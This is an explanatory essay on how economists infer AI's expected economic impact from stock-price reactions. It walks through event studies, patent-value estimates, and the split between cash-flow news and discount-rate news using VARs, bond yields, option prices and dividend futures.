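# What AI-driven stock returns imply about AI's expected economic impact

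## What an abnormal return measures

When a company releases a powerful AI model, or a rival shows that it can build one for less, the market value of AI firms and chipmakers can rise or fall by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day. People who trade on those days are betting on how AI will affect profits. Economists can try to infer from the change in market value how expectations changed, and then what that implies for productivity, output and living standards.

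The main advantage of using share prices is speed. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, points out that direct measures of productivity may need months or years of observation, while share prices respond to news at once if investors are rational. But a share price reflects only the gains that reach the owners of listed firms, and it combines what those owners expect to receive with the return they demand for waiting and bearing risk.

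### Prices, discount rates and benchmarks

A share entitles its holder to part of whatever profit the firm pays out, for as long as the firm lasts. Studies of share-price reactions assume, as McWilliams and Siegel (1997) put it, that the price reflects the discounted value of all future cash flows. If investors expect the firm to pay its owners D1 next year, D2 the year after and so on, then

price = D1/(1 + r) + D2/(1 + r)² + D3/(1 + r)³ + …

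Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. It consists of the interest rate on a safe asset, such as a government bond, plus a risk premium, which is the extra return that investors want for bearing risk. With a safe rate of 4% and a risk premium of 4%, a payment of $100 expected in ten years is worth about $46 today. Let the premium fall to 3% and the same payment is worth about $51. The price has gone up by almost a tenth, and nobody expects a cent more profit. (Separating the two causes takes a formal decomposition of returns, and more data than one day's price.)

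Most shares also move with the market as a whole, for reasons that have nothing to do with the event under study. Researchers therefore subtract the return that a benchmark model predicts for the share, and call the remainder the abnormal return. The usual benchmark is the market model:

Rᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢRₘ + εᵢ

Rᵢ is the return on share i, Rₘ is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500, and εᵢ is whatever the index does not explain. βᵢ is how many percentage points the share usually moves when the index moves by one, and αᵢ is the share's average return when the index is flat. The researcher estimates αᵢ and βᵢ from a period before the event (MacKinlay mentions 120 days), leaving out the event itself so that it doesn't affect the estimates. The abnormal return on the day of the event is Rᵢ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘ).

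A cruder version sets α to zero and β to one, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's. MacKinlay would reserve it for shares with no usable price history, such as those of a company in its first days on the stock exchange. Adding further factors to the market model usually gains little precision, except when the sample firms all come from a single industry, as AI firms roughly do. But an industry index full of technology shares would absorb much of the AI news that the researcher is trying to measure.

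Suppose, for illustration, that listed AI firms are together worth $20 trillion. A laboratory releases a new model, and that day the firms' shares rise by 3.7% while the whole market rises by 1%. The firms' β is 1.2 and their α is close to zero, so the market model predicts a rise of 1.2%. The abnormal return is the remaining 2.5%, or $500 billion.

### What the $500 billion leaves out

The $500 billion gain measures a change in investors' expectations about AI. The $20 trillion value already reflected what they expected the day before. The same gain could come from investors who had expected almost nothing from AI and now expect slightly more, or from investors who had expected an economic transformation and now expect it some months sooner. Small reactions to AI news are therefore compatible with enormous expectations, provided that investors formed them earlier. Estimating the level of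 those expectations requires comparing the level of prices with a model of what the firms should be worth.

Nor does the price register the whole revision on the day if investors saw the news coming. Suppose they gave the release a probability q. Write V1 for the value of the AI firms if it happens and V0 for their value if it does not. Leaving aside any premium for the risk itself, the firms are worth qV1 + (1 − q)V0 beforehand and V1 afterwards, so the price moves by

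V1 − [qV1 + (1 − q)V0] = (1 − q)(V1 − V0).

At q = 50%, a gain of $500 billion implies that the release makes a difference of $1 trillion. Other values of q give very different answers.

| Probability investors gave the release | Difference in value that a $500 billion gain implies |
|---|---|
| 10% | $556 billion |
| 50% | $1 trillion |
| 80% | $2.5 trillion |
| 95% | $10 trillion |

In the bottom row, half the value of the AI industry depends on one release, which is hard to believe. A researcher who put q at 90% instead would get $5 trillion. When news is widely expected, the estimate depends mostly on the guess about q and much less on the share price.

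Subtracting the market's return can also remove part of AI's expected economic impact. Suppose the index rose by 1% because the new model led investors to expect that AI will raise profits at banks, hospitals and shops. The market model would subtract $240 billion from the gain of the AI firms (1.2% of $20 trillion), and the calculation would leave out the gains of all other firms. The abnormal return therefore measures how much more AI firms gained than the market's rise would predict. If news lifted every firm in its usual proportion to the market, the abnormal return would be zero.

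The abnormal return understates the gain even when the news affects only AI firms, because those firms are part of the index. If they make up a quarter of it, a release that raises their value by a percentage g raises the index by g/4, and with a β of 1.2 the calculation subtracts 0.3g. An abnormal return of 2.5% would then correspond to a true gain of about 3.6%, or $714 billion. Using the raw return avoids this problem but includes the effects of any interest-rate decisions and oil-price moves that day.

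### From returns to dollars: the case of patents

Economists have taken the conversion from returns to dollars furthest with patents. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) valued 1.8 million US patents from 1926 to 2010. They aimed to estimate the present value of the monopoly profits a patent brings its owner. The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day, which fixes the date of the news. Trading in the firm's shares picks up slightly over the next two days, so Kogan and colleagues use the firm's return from Tuesday to Thursday, minus the market's return.

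Three days of returns on a single share are mostly noise. Kogan and colleagues split the return into R = v + ε, where v is the value of the patent as a fraction of the firm's market value and ε is everything else that happened to the firm. They assume that ε follows a normal distribution centred on zero. For v they assume a normal distribution cut off at zero, since a patent should not be worth less than nothing. The best estimate of v, given the return, is then

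E[v | R] = δR + √δ · σ · φ(z)/Φ(z), with z = √δ · R/σ.

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The important quantity is δ, the signal-to-noise ratio: the variance parameter of v divided by the sum of the variance parameters of v and ε. Kogan and colleagues estimate it from the extra volatility of returns when a firm receives a patent, and get about 0.0145.

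Because the signal is so weak, the filter's estimate of a patent's value barely depends on the return. Suppose a firm's noise has a standard deviation of 4%. If its shares beat the market by 5% over the three days, the estimate is 0.41% of the firm's value. If they match the market, it is 0.38%, and if they trail the market by 5%, it is still 0.36%.

Kogan and colleagues then multiply by the firm's market value and divide by the number of patents it received that day. They also correct for anticipation by dividing by (1 − q), as in the invented release, because investors often knew that an application was pending and the grant resolved only the remaining doubt. Carley, Hegde and Marco, in *What is the Probability of Receiving a US Patent?*, followed 2.15 million applications filed between 1996 and 2005, of which 55.8% became patents without using procedures that create related applications.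 Kogan and colleagues use 56% as the probability for every patent, so they multiply every value by 1/0.44, or 2.27. A single rate is only a rough approximation, since Carley and colleagues found that success rates fell over their period, particularly for drugs and medical instruments and for computers and communications. A computing application with a 45% chance of success would need a multiplier of only 1.82.

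The correction also assumes that investors already know what the patent is worth and are unsure only whether the patent office will grant it. Kogan and colleagues also work out the case where investors don't know the value. If the patent is worth ξ, investors had guessed ξ̂, and the probability of a grant was π, the price moves by (1 − π)ξ + π(ξ − ξ̂). The second term is the surprise about quality. For AI models it may well be the larger term, because investors often know roughly when a release is due but not how good the model will be. If they were certain of the release, π is 1 and the entire $500 billion is the difference between what the model is worth and what they had expected it to be worth, so dividing by (1 − q) would be a mistake.

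The estimated patent values are very uneven. The mean is $10.4 million and the median $3.2 million, in 1982 dollars, and the top 1% are worth more than $121 million each. Individual cases look fairly sensible. Genex, a biotechnology company, beat the market by 67% in the three days after it received a patent on a class of binding proteins in 1990. IBM's 2001 patent on a system for reserving the toilet on an aeroplane drew a slightly negative return, and IBM later let it lapse, although its 21 citations by other patents put it in the top fifth of its year. Amazon's shares rose by 34%, or $900 million, in the two days after it won a patent on recommendations drawn from shopping carts in 2001. If the noise in Amazon's returns had a standard deviation of 8 to 10%, the formula filters out nearly all of that rise and credits the patent with about one of the 34 percentage points.

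The level of these values is questionable because the filtered return averages 0.32%, while the raw return averages only 0.07%. The two averages should agree, since noise that centres on zero should cancel out over 1.8 million patents. The dollar figures seem to depend more on the extra volatility in grant weeks, and on the assumption that no patent has a negative value, than on the average price move. *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) also finds a very small average move. In its data for 1980 to 2019, the three-day abnormal return is about 0.025 percentage points higher when a firm receives a patent than when it does not.

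The values work better as a ranking. Kogan and colleagues find that they rise with the number of later citations, and that a firm whose measured innovation is one standard deviation higher grows by an extra 2.5% to 4.6% over five years. Arora and colleagues also accept using the values as a variable to help explain later outcomes, provided that researchers correct the margins of error, but they object to using them to compare groups of patents.

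### What investors paid for AI patents

The Chicago Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026), a short study, centres on such a comparison. It values patents from 1986 to 2019 by the method of Kogan and colleagues and identifies the AI ones by keywords in their titles. The average estimated value, in 2024 dollars, is $71.5 million for AI patents, $51.3 million for software patents (a class that includes the AI ones) and $34.7 million for patents that do not involve AI.

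Arora and colleagues explain why such gaps are hard to interpret. The standard method treats all the patents a firm receives in a year as coming from one distribution of values, so it shrinks any real difference between types. When they compared patents by large and small teams of inventors, the standard method gave a gap of $1.9 million, and a version that allowed two distributions gave $5.1 million. The same bias would make the estimated premium on AI patents too small. Comparisons between firms can make the premium too large, because the method automatically assigns higher patent values to firms with more volatile shares.

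Firm size probably matters even more. In Kogan and colleagues' data, the filtered return ranges from 0.14% at the 5th percentile to 0.68% at the 95th, while the dollar values range from $40,000 to $38 million. Nearly all of the spread in dollar values must come from the firm's market value and the number of patents it received that day. If AI patents tend to belong to giant companies, their average dollar value will be high regardless of what investors think of AI.

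In *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) exclude software and data-processing companies and compare AI patents with other patents from the same industry and technology class, for the years 2001 to 2023. They find a premium of about 6% for AI patents, whereas the Chicago Fed's averages differ by a factor of two. The samples differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the much smaller premium suggests that much of the raw gap reflects who owns AI patents.

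The Chicago Fed also tests whether firms with valuable AI patents later grow faster. It divides the value of a firm's new patents by the firm's capital and compares this ratio with growth over the next five years, controlling for firm size, sector and year. The table shows the extra growth associated with a patent worth $270,000, which equals one standard deviation of the ratio for AI patents.

| Outcome after five years | AI patents | Software patents | Non-AI patents |
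|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.25% | 0.17% | 0.008% |
| Revenue | 1.02% | 0.12% | 0.006% |
| Employment | 0.83% | 0.11% | 0.005% |
| Total factor productivity | 0.31% | 0.02% | 0.001% |

Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour, capital and other measurable inputs used to produce it. The AI figures are all statistically significant, but they are correlations. A dollar of AI patent value is unlikely to do more than a hundred times as much for a firm as a dollar of other patent value. More likely, AI patents were so rare in these years that having one was a sign the firm was going to grow anyway. The figures also can't be scaled up, since an average AI patent is worth about 265 times $270,000 and no one would expect it to raise revenue by 270%.

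When the Chicago Fed combines firms into narrow industries, the estimated effects on employment, profits, capital and productivity after five years are about as large as before but no longer statistically significant. It attributes this to the small number of firms involved, since only about one in twenty had adopted AI by February 2024. The patents also date from before the generative AI boom. A patent records an invention, not its use, and Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that measures of AI invention, AI use and investors' perceptions can lead to different conclusions. If a few firms patent a technology that many firms use, it could matter a great deal to the economy but barely affect the patent holders' share prices.

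### From a return to a total benefit

The patent studies cover the first part of a longer chain of inference:

abnormal return → market value → future profits → output → total benefit

Multiplying the 2.5% return by $20 trillion gives a $500 billion gain in market value, subject to the doubts about anticipation and the benchmark. To convert that gain to profits, we have to estimate how much of it came from a lower discount rate, and then what stream of extra profit would justify the rest. Converting profits to output requires an estimate of how the two move together, because profits are only one part of output. The last step, estimating the total benefit of an innovation, depends on the capture share, which is the fraction of that benefit its producers keep as profit.

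Chen and colleagues treat the private value of an AI patent as a lower bound on its value to society, because other firms learn from the invention. This is reasonable but not guaranteed. Kogan and colleagues point out that a patent can be a minor advance and still earn its owner a great deal by keeping competitors out. They also find that a firm grows by 2.7% to 5.1% less over five years when its rivals become more innovative by one standard deviation and it does not. Some of what shareholders gain on the day of an announcement may therefore be money that other firms' shareholders will lose.

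## Separating profit news from discount-rate news

Suppose investors expect the hypothetical AI firms to pay their owners $800 billion next year and 4% more every year after that. At a total price of $20 trillion, buyers can expect a return of 8% a year. Two simple changes could each add $500 billion to the price. Investors could expect every payment to be 2.5% larger, which means an extra $20 billion next year, or they could expect the same payments and accept a return of 7.9% a year.

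If expected payments rose, the gain is evidence that investors expect AI firms to earn more, and someone who buys after the announcement can still expect 8% a year. If the required return fell, investors have not become more optimistic about AI profits, and today's gain comes with slightly lower returns from now on. No one can observe the required return, and a fall of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to produce the entire $500 billion gain.

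Economists call a change in expected payments "cash-flow news" and a change in expected future returns "discount-rate news." The standard method for separating them starts from an identity that John Campbell and Robert Shiller published in 1988.

### The Campbell-Shiller identity

Write P₀ for today's share price, and P₁ and D₁ for the price and dividend one period later. The log return, which is close to the ordinary percentage return when moves are small, is

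r₁ = log(P₁ + D₁) − log P₀.

The log of a sum does not split into a log price and a log dividend, so Campbell and Shiller replaced it with a weighted average of the two. With small letters for logs,

r₁ ≈ k + ρp₁ + (1 − ρ)d₁ − p₀.

The weight ρ is P/(P + D), where P is the price and D is the dividend, calculated at the average dividend-price ratio. (The exact formula is ρ = 1/(1 + eˣ), where x is the average of d − p.) If shares usually cost 25 times their yearly dividend, ρ is 25/26, or about 0.96. The constant k drops out later. The approximation is accurate when the dividend-price ratio stays fairly close to its average. It does not work for a company that pays no dividend, and studies of single firms often use accounting profits instead.

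Subtracting d₀ from both sides and rearranging gives

p₀ − d₀ ≈ k + Δd₁ − r₁ + ρ(p₁ − d₁),

where Δd₁ is the growth of the dividend, d₁ − d₀. The same equation holds one period later, so p₁ − d₁ can make way for its own version of the right-hand side, and so on without end:

p₀ − d₀ ≈ constant + (Δd₁ − r₁) + ρ(Δd₂ − r₂) + ρ²(Δd₃ − r₃) + …

If we assume that prices do not grow faster than dividends forever, it follows arithmetically that when shares are expensive relative to their dividends, either dividends will grow quickly or returns will be low.

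Campbell (1990), in *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns*, applied the identity to news. Suppose that news arrives during period 1. Investors already knew p₀ − d₀, so the news cannot change it, and the revisions to their expectations of everything on the right must add up to zero. The revision to r₁ is the unexpected part of the return. Moving it to the left gives

r₁ − E₀r₁ = (E₁ − E₀)[Δd₁ + ρΔd₂ + ρ²Δd₃ + …] − (E₁ − E₀)[ρr₂ + ρ²r₃ + …],

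where E₀ stands for expectations before the news and E₁ for expectations after it. In words, the unexpected return equals cash-flow news minus discount-rate news. The minus sign is there because, with dividends unchanged, shares can only deliver higher returns later if their price falls now.

### Estimating the two terms

Both sums contain investors' expectations for all future periods, which nobody records, so Campbell used a forecasting model's predictions in their place. The model was a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of regressions that predict each of several variables from the previous period's values of all of them. Campbell's three variables were the return on the New York Stock Exchange index, the ratio of the past year's dividends to the price, and the one-month Treasury bill rate minus its average over the previous year.

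Each period the variables differ from their forecasts, and the model shows how these surprises change the forecast of next period's return, the return after that and so on. If A is the matrix of regression coefficients and u the list of surprises, the forecasts for j periods ahead change by Aʲu. Weighting the changes in forecast returns by ρʲ and adding them up gives the discount-rate news:

discount-rate news = first element of ρA(I − ρA)⁻¹u.

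Here I is the identity matrix. Cash-flow news is the part of the unexpected return that discount-rate news does not explain, so the model does not have to forecast monthly dividends, which are highly seasonal.

A two-variable system is small enough to work through by hand. Engsted, Pedersen and Tanggaard (2010) estimated one in *Pitfalls in VAR based return decompositions*, from yearly US data for 1871 to 2008, with ρ = 0.96:

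- next year's return = 0.098 × return + 0.080 × dividend-price ratio
- next year's dividend-price ratio = 0.182 × return + 0.895 × dividend-price ratio

All variables are in logs and measured from their averages. Suppose the market returns 10 percentage points more than the system predicted, and the dividend-price ratio ends the year 10% below its forecast. This means dividends were almost exactly as expected. The forecast of next year's return changes by 0.098 × 10 − 0.080 × 10, or +0.18 points, and the forecast of next year's dividend-price ratio changes by 0.182 × 10 − 0.895 × 10, or −7.13%. Putting these two numbers back into the equations gives the changes for the following year, and repeating this step gives the changes for later years.

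| Years after the gain | Change in forecast return (points) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 | 0.96 | +0.17 |
| 2 | −0.55 | 0.92 | −0.51 |
| 3 | −0.56 | 0.88 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.52 | 0.85 | −0.44 |
| 5 and later | shrinks by about 9% a year | falling | −3.12 |
| Total | | | −4.4 |

Lower expected returns therefore account for 4.4 of the 10 points, which leaves 5.6 points of cash-flow news. This is a fairly bold conclusion for a year in which dividends were close to expectations. The split also depends mostly on expected returns five or more years ahead, and therefore on the estimate that 89.5% of any gap in the dividend-price ratio remains a year later.

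### What moves the whole market

Using monthly data for 1927 to 1988, Campbell attributed 37% of the variance of unexpected returns to cash-flow news, 28% to discount-rate news, and the remaining 35% to the covariance between the two. Good news about dividends usually came with lower expected returns, so prices rose by more than the dividends alone would have justified.

The results before and after 1951 are very different, however. The Federal Reserve held interest rates almost constant until that year, and Campbell estimated the system separately for 1952 to 1988. In those years cash-flow news accounts for only 13% of the variance and discount-rate news for 77%. Crediting half of the joint part to each side turns these shares into an average split of a given gain. On that basis, an unexpected 10% rise in the market contained about 5.4 points of cash-flow news over the whole period, but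 only 1.8 points after 1951.

Discount rates matter so much because changes in expected returns persist, even though Campbell's variables predict only 2.4% of the variation in monthly returns (6.5% after 1951). Suppose the expected monthly return rises by one percentage point and then fades back. If half of the rise remains after each month, the price falls by about 2%. If three quarters remains, it falls by 4%, and if nine tenths remains, by 10%. Campbell estimates that a typical one-point rise in the expected monthly return goes with a capital loss of 4 to 5%. By comparison, a permanent one-point rise in a yearly discount rate would lower the price by about 24% at ρ = 0.96.

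### Why single firms look different

Tuomo Vuolteenaho reported in 2002 that cash-flow news is the main driver of individual companies' returns. Campbell, Polk and Vuolteenaho repeated the analysis in *Growth or Glamour?* (2009), using almost 159,000 yearly observations of US firms from 1929 to 2000. Their model includes each firm's return, its book value relative to its market value, and its average profitability over up to five years. After subtracting the market's return, they attribute 97% of the variance in firms' returns to cash-flow news and 3% to discount-rate news. With the market's return included, cash-flow news accounts for 80% and discount-rate news for 20%.

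These results are compatible with Campbell's because most news about a firm's profits concerns that firm alone. For example, a company wins a contract that a competitor loses, or a drug fails in trials. Campbell and colleagues put the standard deviation of a firm's own cash-flow news at about 38% a year. If that news were independent across 1,000 firms of equal size, the standard deviation of their average would be only 1.2%. A change in the return that investors require from shares in general affects all 1,000 firms at once, so it doesn't average out.

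An abnormal return also excludes the market's movement, so these figures support reading a company's stock-price reaction to its own patent or product as mostly profit news. The case for reading a gain across all AI firms that way is much weaker, because averaging over the firms removes news that affects only one of them but leaves any change in the return that investors require from AI shares as a group. Most of these firms' expected profits also lie far in the future, which makes their prices unusually sensitive to discount rates. Cash-flow news is less dominant in recent decades, too. For 1963 to 2000, Campbell and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of almost 16% for firm-level discount-rate news, compared with 7% for the whole period.

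A lower discount rate may cause some of the cash-flow news. After 1963, the profit outlook improved more for growth companies (those with a high price relative to book value) than for cheaply priced ones when the market's discount rate fell, possibly because some growth companies have projects that pay off only if they can raise money on good terms. The decomposition would count those extra profits as cash-flow news, even though they resulted from a change in the return investors require.

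### How much depends on the chosen predictors

Chen and Zhao (2009), in *Return Decomposition*, object that the usual variables predict returns so poorly that no one can measure discount-rate news accurately. Since cash-flow news is the residual, any error in discount-rate news carries over to it in full. They tested the method on US Treasury bonds, whose payments are fixed in dollars. Cash-flow news for these bonds should be zero, but the estimates varied at least as much as those for discount-rate news.

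Engsted and colleagues show that the bond test went wrong for a different reason. Chen and Zhao used returns in excess of a short-term interest rate, and the decomposition of an excess return has an extra term for news about future interest rates. Their residual captured this term, which need not be zero.

Campbell and colleagues reply that it makes no difference which of the two terms is the residual. The identity ties together returns, dividend growth and the dividend-price ratio, so a system that forecasts any two of them implicitly forecasts the third. Engsted and colleagues agree, provided that both versions use the same information and that this information includes the share price. In their data, dividend news accounts for 47% of the variance in a system with all three variables, whichever term is the residual. When they leave out either returns or dividend growth, the share is 50%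 in one case and 38% in the other.

The reply answers the complaint about residuals but not the one about predictors, which Campbell and colleagues largely concede. Chen and Zhao had reported that reasonable changes to the predictors reverse an earlier finding about which stocks are most exposed to market-wide profit news. Campbell and colleagues reproduced those reversals. They reply, among other things, that some of the reversals come from systems without a price ratio that predicts returns well, and that none is statistically significant. The choice of predictors had an even more striking effect in Campbell's original paper, where replacing the dividend-price ratio with the gap in yield between low- and high-quality corporate bonds raised the share of cash-flow news from 37% to 169%, with a standard error of 72 percentage points. A large negative joint term offset the increase.

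The main system in *Growth or Glamour?* gives a very different answer from the worked example. Its variables are the market's return in excess of the Treasury bill rate, the gap between long and short interest rates, the price relative to ten years of average earnings, and a measure of how expensive small growth companies are. If the market unexpectedly gains 10%, the price-earnings ratio rises by 10%, and nothing else changes, the published coefficients attribute 9.5 points of the gain to lower future returns and 0.5 to profits. Applied mechanically to the AI firms' $500 billion, the worked example's system would imply that investors had raised the value of expected profits by $280 billion, while the system in *Growth or Glamour?* would imply $23 billion.

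### Why past data suit AI poorly

The $23 billion shows how a VAR accounts for optimism about a new technology. If investors learned with certainty that AI would double corporate profits within ten years, prices would jump at once but average past earnings would not change, so the price-earnings ratio would jump too. The VAR would then attribute about 95% of the gain to lower future returns, because its estimates don't include the news about profits and reflect only the pattern from 1928 to 2001, when high price-earnings ratios tended to come before low returns.

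Adding better predictors would not help much. A regression can estimate how a variable such as AI capability predicts profits only from periods in which that variable moved and profits followed. The samples include the spread of electricity, cars and computers, but no economy whose growth rate rose several-fold, and AI investors may be partly pricing in such a rise. Campbell warns that investors may know more than his variables capture, which could shift the split in either direction.

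The method also relies on the dividend-price ratio returning to its past average. Campbell tested how much this matters by simulating markets with unpredictable returns, so that all news was cash-flow news. When the simulated ratio also had no tendency to return to an average, 46% of the simulations rejected the true cash-flow explanation more strongly than the real data for 1927 to 1988 did. None reproduced the results for 1952 to 1988, so the evidence that discount rates moved post-war prices is solid. But a technology that permanently changed profit growth would also change the normal dividend-price ratio, and a VAR fitted to older data would still forecast a return to the old one.

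Campbell also found that news about real interest rates (those adjusted for inflation) accounted for about 1% of the variance of returns, and Campbell and Ammer (1991), in *What Moves the Stock and Bond Markets?*, found that real rates had little effect on post-war share prices. Faster growth from AI could raise real rates by much more than anything did in those decades.

Even a perfectly estimated VAR would measure what someone forecasting from its variables should have expected, rather than what investors believe. If buyers of AI shares are too optimistic about profits, their later returns will disappoint, and the decomposition will classify today's gain as discount-rate news even though the buyers were expecting higher profits.

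Surveys of forecasts measure beliefs more directly than a VAR does. Chen and Zhao's earlier paper, *What Drives Stock Price Movement?* (2007), uses consensus forecasts of company cash flows instead of a VAR. It finds that over horizons of more than three years, cash-flow news is far more important than discount-rate news, both for single firms and for the market as a whole. It also finds that averaging across firms makes only a secondary difference, which casts some doubt on averaging as the explanation for the gap between Vuolteenaho's results and Campbell's. But analysts usually publish detailed forecasts for only a few years ahead, and in the invented example, 83% of the AI firms' value comes from payments more than five years away.

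## Splitting the price move on a single announcement day

Because the past year's dividends don't change within a day, a VAR that relies on the dividend-price ratio splits nearly every one-day gain in the same proportion. Engsted and colleagues' two-variable system would attribute 44% of an unexpected gain to lower future returns, whether the cause was a better AI model, a cut in interest rates or a ceasefire.

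*A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables* (Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2022, revised 2025) avoids this problem with a method that needs no regression. The method calculates how much each observed change in bond yields, option prices and profit forecasts should have moved share prices. Most of these inputs are market prices, so researchers can apply most of the method to a single day.

### How much each change moves the price

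Let wₙ be the fraction of today's share price that comes from the dividend expected n years ahead. Two rules follow from the present-value formula:

- If the expected dividend in year n rises by x%, the price rises by wₙ times x%.
- If the discount rate for year n rises by y percentage points, the price falls by about y% times the combined weight of all dividends from year n onwards.

For example, if the year-10 dividend makes up 2% of the price, raising that dividend by 10% raises the price by 0.2%. If dividends from year 10 onwards make up 90% of the price, a one-percentage-point rise in the discount rate for year 10 lowers the price by about 0.9%.

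When the discount rate rises by y points in every future year, applying the second rule to each year and adding up gives

percentage fall in price ≈ y × (w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + …).

Apart from a factor close to one, the sum in brackets is the share's duration, the percentage change in its price when the discount rate changes by one point. For payments that grow at a constant rate, duration equals 1/(discount rate − growth rate). The hypothetical AI firms have a discount rate of 8% and a growth rate of 4%, so their duration is 25, and a fall of a tenth of a point in the discount rate added 2.5% to their value.

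Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen take the weights from dividend futures, contracts that pay the dividends of an index's companies for one year. S&P 500 contracts extend ten years ahead. For later years, they assume the weights shrink at a constant rate, which they calculate from the part of the index's value not accounted for by the first ten years of dividends. On average, the first ten years of dividends account for 18% of the index's value and the first thirty for 42%.

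### Real yields and option prices

For the riskless part of the discount rate, Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen use Treasury inflation-protected securities, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yields on these bonds give a real interest rate for each of the next thirty years. (For the years before 2010, they subtract the inflation rate implied by swap contracts from ordinary Treasury yields.)

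No market quotes the equity premium, which is the risk premium on shares as a whole. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen estimate it from option prices with a formula that the economist Ian Martin published in 2017:

equity premium ≥ (2/S²) × [∫ put(K) dK + ∫ call(K) dK],

where the first integral runs from 0 to F and the second from F upwards. S is the current level of the index, and F is the price agreed today for buying the index at a chosen future date. put(K) is the price of an option to sell the index at K on that date, and call(K) is the price of an option to buy it at K. Both rise when investors expect large moves or will pay more to insure against them. If options imply a volatility of 20% over the next year, the formula gives a premium of about 4%, which is 0.2 squared. At a volatility of 30% it gives about 9%.

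The formula gives a minimum because the true premium equals the right-hand side minus the covariance between M × R and R. R is the market's return, and M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state. M tends to be low when R is high, because people are richer then. If investors dislike risk enough, M falls proportionally more than R rises, so the covariance is negative and the true premium is higher than the formula's value.

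Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen treat the lower bound on the premium as the premium itself. To check this, they regress the market's later returns above the riskless rate on the bound, using data from 1996 to 2022. If the bound equalled the premium, the slope should be one. Their estimates range from 1.36 to 2.04 depending on the horizon, but in most cases the standard errors are too large to rule out a slope of one. If the true slope is above one, the premium moves by more than the bound, and the method would attribute too little of a price move to the premium. The one-year bound has a correlation of 0.72 with the ten-year premiums that asset managers report.

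Yields and option prices can be used to split a single day's price move, but they leave a remainder. This remainder includes news about dividends, any change in real yields beyond year 30, and any change in the equity premium beyond year 2, where the options data end. To separate these, Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen add analysts' profit forecasts, which limits them to monthly data.

### The S&P 500 from 2005 to 2023

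The table shows how they account for the index's 144% gain after inflation over these years, excluding dividends. The cumulative effects multiply.

| Source of the gain | Cumulative effect | Standard deviation of the yearly effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dividends | +117% | 8 points |
| Real yields | −9% | 18 points |
| Equity premium | +24% | 22 points |
| Total | +144% | 17 points |

Profits explain most of the rise over two decades, but discount rates explain more of the variation in yearly gains. Changes in yields and the premium together account for 52% of the variance, changes in expected dividends for 20%, and the covariance between these two components for the remaining 28%.

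The mix also varied from one decline to the next. The index lost 39.5% in 2008 through the end of November, with higher premiums accounting for 23.0 percentage points and lower expected dividends for 16.6. In the first half of 2022 it lost 23.8%, mostly because real yields rose. These two episodes would have been hard to distinguish using a method with fixed coefficients.

The method works less well for December 2008, when the Federal Reserve signalled that it might buy Treasury bonds and the 20-year real yield fell by 1.37 percentage points within the month. Under the duration rule, share prices should have risen sharply, but they hardly moved. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen infer that the equity premium rose enough to keep the return investors required from shares about the same. Over twelve-month periods, changes in the premium offset 89% of the effect of yields on average. Part of this offset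 could be an artefact, since the premium beyond year 2 is whatever remains after subtracting everything else. But asset managers' own premium estimates also tend to rise when Treasury yields fall. A fall in yields on the day of an AI release is therefore weak evidence that the discount rate on shares fell by the same amount.

### A test on Federal Reserve announcements

Interest-rate decisions are an easier case than AI releases, because the Federal Reserve publishes them at a scheduled time and trading data show how bonds and shares react within half an hour. In 2005, Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner used a monthly VAR to split the market's reaction to surprise decisions and found almost no role for real interest rates. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2026), in *The Effect of the Federal Reserve on the Stock Market*, instead apply their method to the yield changes in that half hour. An unexpected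 one-percentage-point rise in the policy rate lowers the market by 3.3%, and yields account for 1.1 points of that fall. With a broader measure of the surprise that covers interest-rate expectations for the following year, the market falls by 4.8% and yields account for 3.6 points.

These estimates rely on Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen's assumption that yields beyond about year 12, where the half-hour data stop, did not change. If yields for years 13 to 30 instead moved as much as those for years 9 to 12, the 1.1 points would disappear and the 3.6 would shrink to 2.1.

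In *Movements in Yields, not the Equity Premium*, Nagel and Xu (2024) use dividend futures to work out how far yields alone would have moved the index, and conclude that yields explain most of the reaction. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen reply that Nagel and Xu seem to have assumed overly long maturities for the bonds behind the data. The same assumption would raise Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen's own estimates from 1.1 to 2.4 and from 3.6 to 7.7. So even with ideal timing, the estimated share of discount-rate news ranges from almost nothing to more than the whole reaction. Measuring yields directly still makes sense, because a VAR would assign the same split to every announcement, and this uncertainty would not be visible.

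### What dividend futures add

Dividend futures also show which years' dividends investors have revalued. The buyer pays only when the contract ends, so the riskless interest rate drops out of the price:

futures price = latest dividend × expected growth/(1 + risk premium).

Here expected growth is the ratio of the expected future dividend to the latest one, and the risk premium covers the whole period until payment. If the premium has not fallen, the change in the futures price is a lower bound on the change in expected growth. For instance, if the price falls by 17%, investors have cut their expected dividend by at most 17%.

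Gormsen and Koijen (2020) applied this reasoning to the pandemic in *Coronavirus*. By 20 July 2020, the prices of two-year dividend futures implied dividend cuts of at most 17% in the United States and Japan and 28% in the European Union, compared with 1 January. To get a best estimate as well as a limit, they regressed past dividend growth on the ratio of current dividends to futures prices. The regression explains 58% of the variation in dividend growth from 2006 to 2017. It implied that expected dividend growth over the next year had fallen by 8% in the United States and Japan and 14% in the European Union. They then multiplied these falls by 0.22, the typical change in GDP for each unit change in dividends during downturns, to get falls in expected GDP growth of about 2% and 3%.

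Between 20 and 26 March, as news of a fiscal stimulus bill spread, share prices rose by around 10%, but futures on the next few years' dividends fell slightly. The news had raised the value of distant dividends, because investors either expected larger dividends or discounted them less. If a new AI model lifted the index while futures on the next ten years' dividends stayed flat, the same conclusion would hold for dividends more than ten years away.

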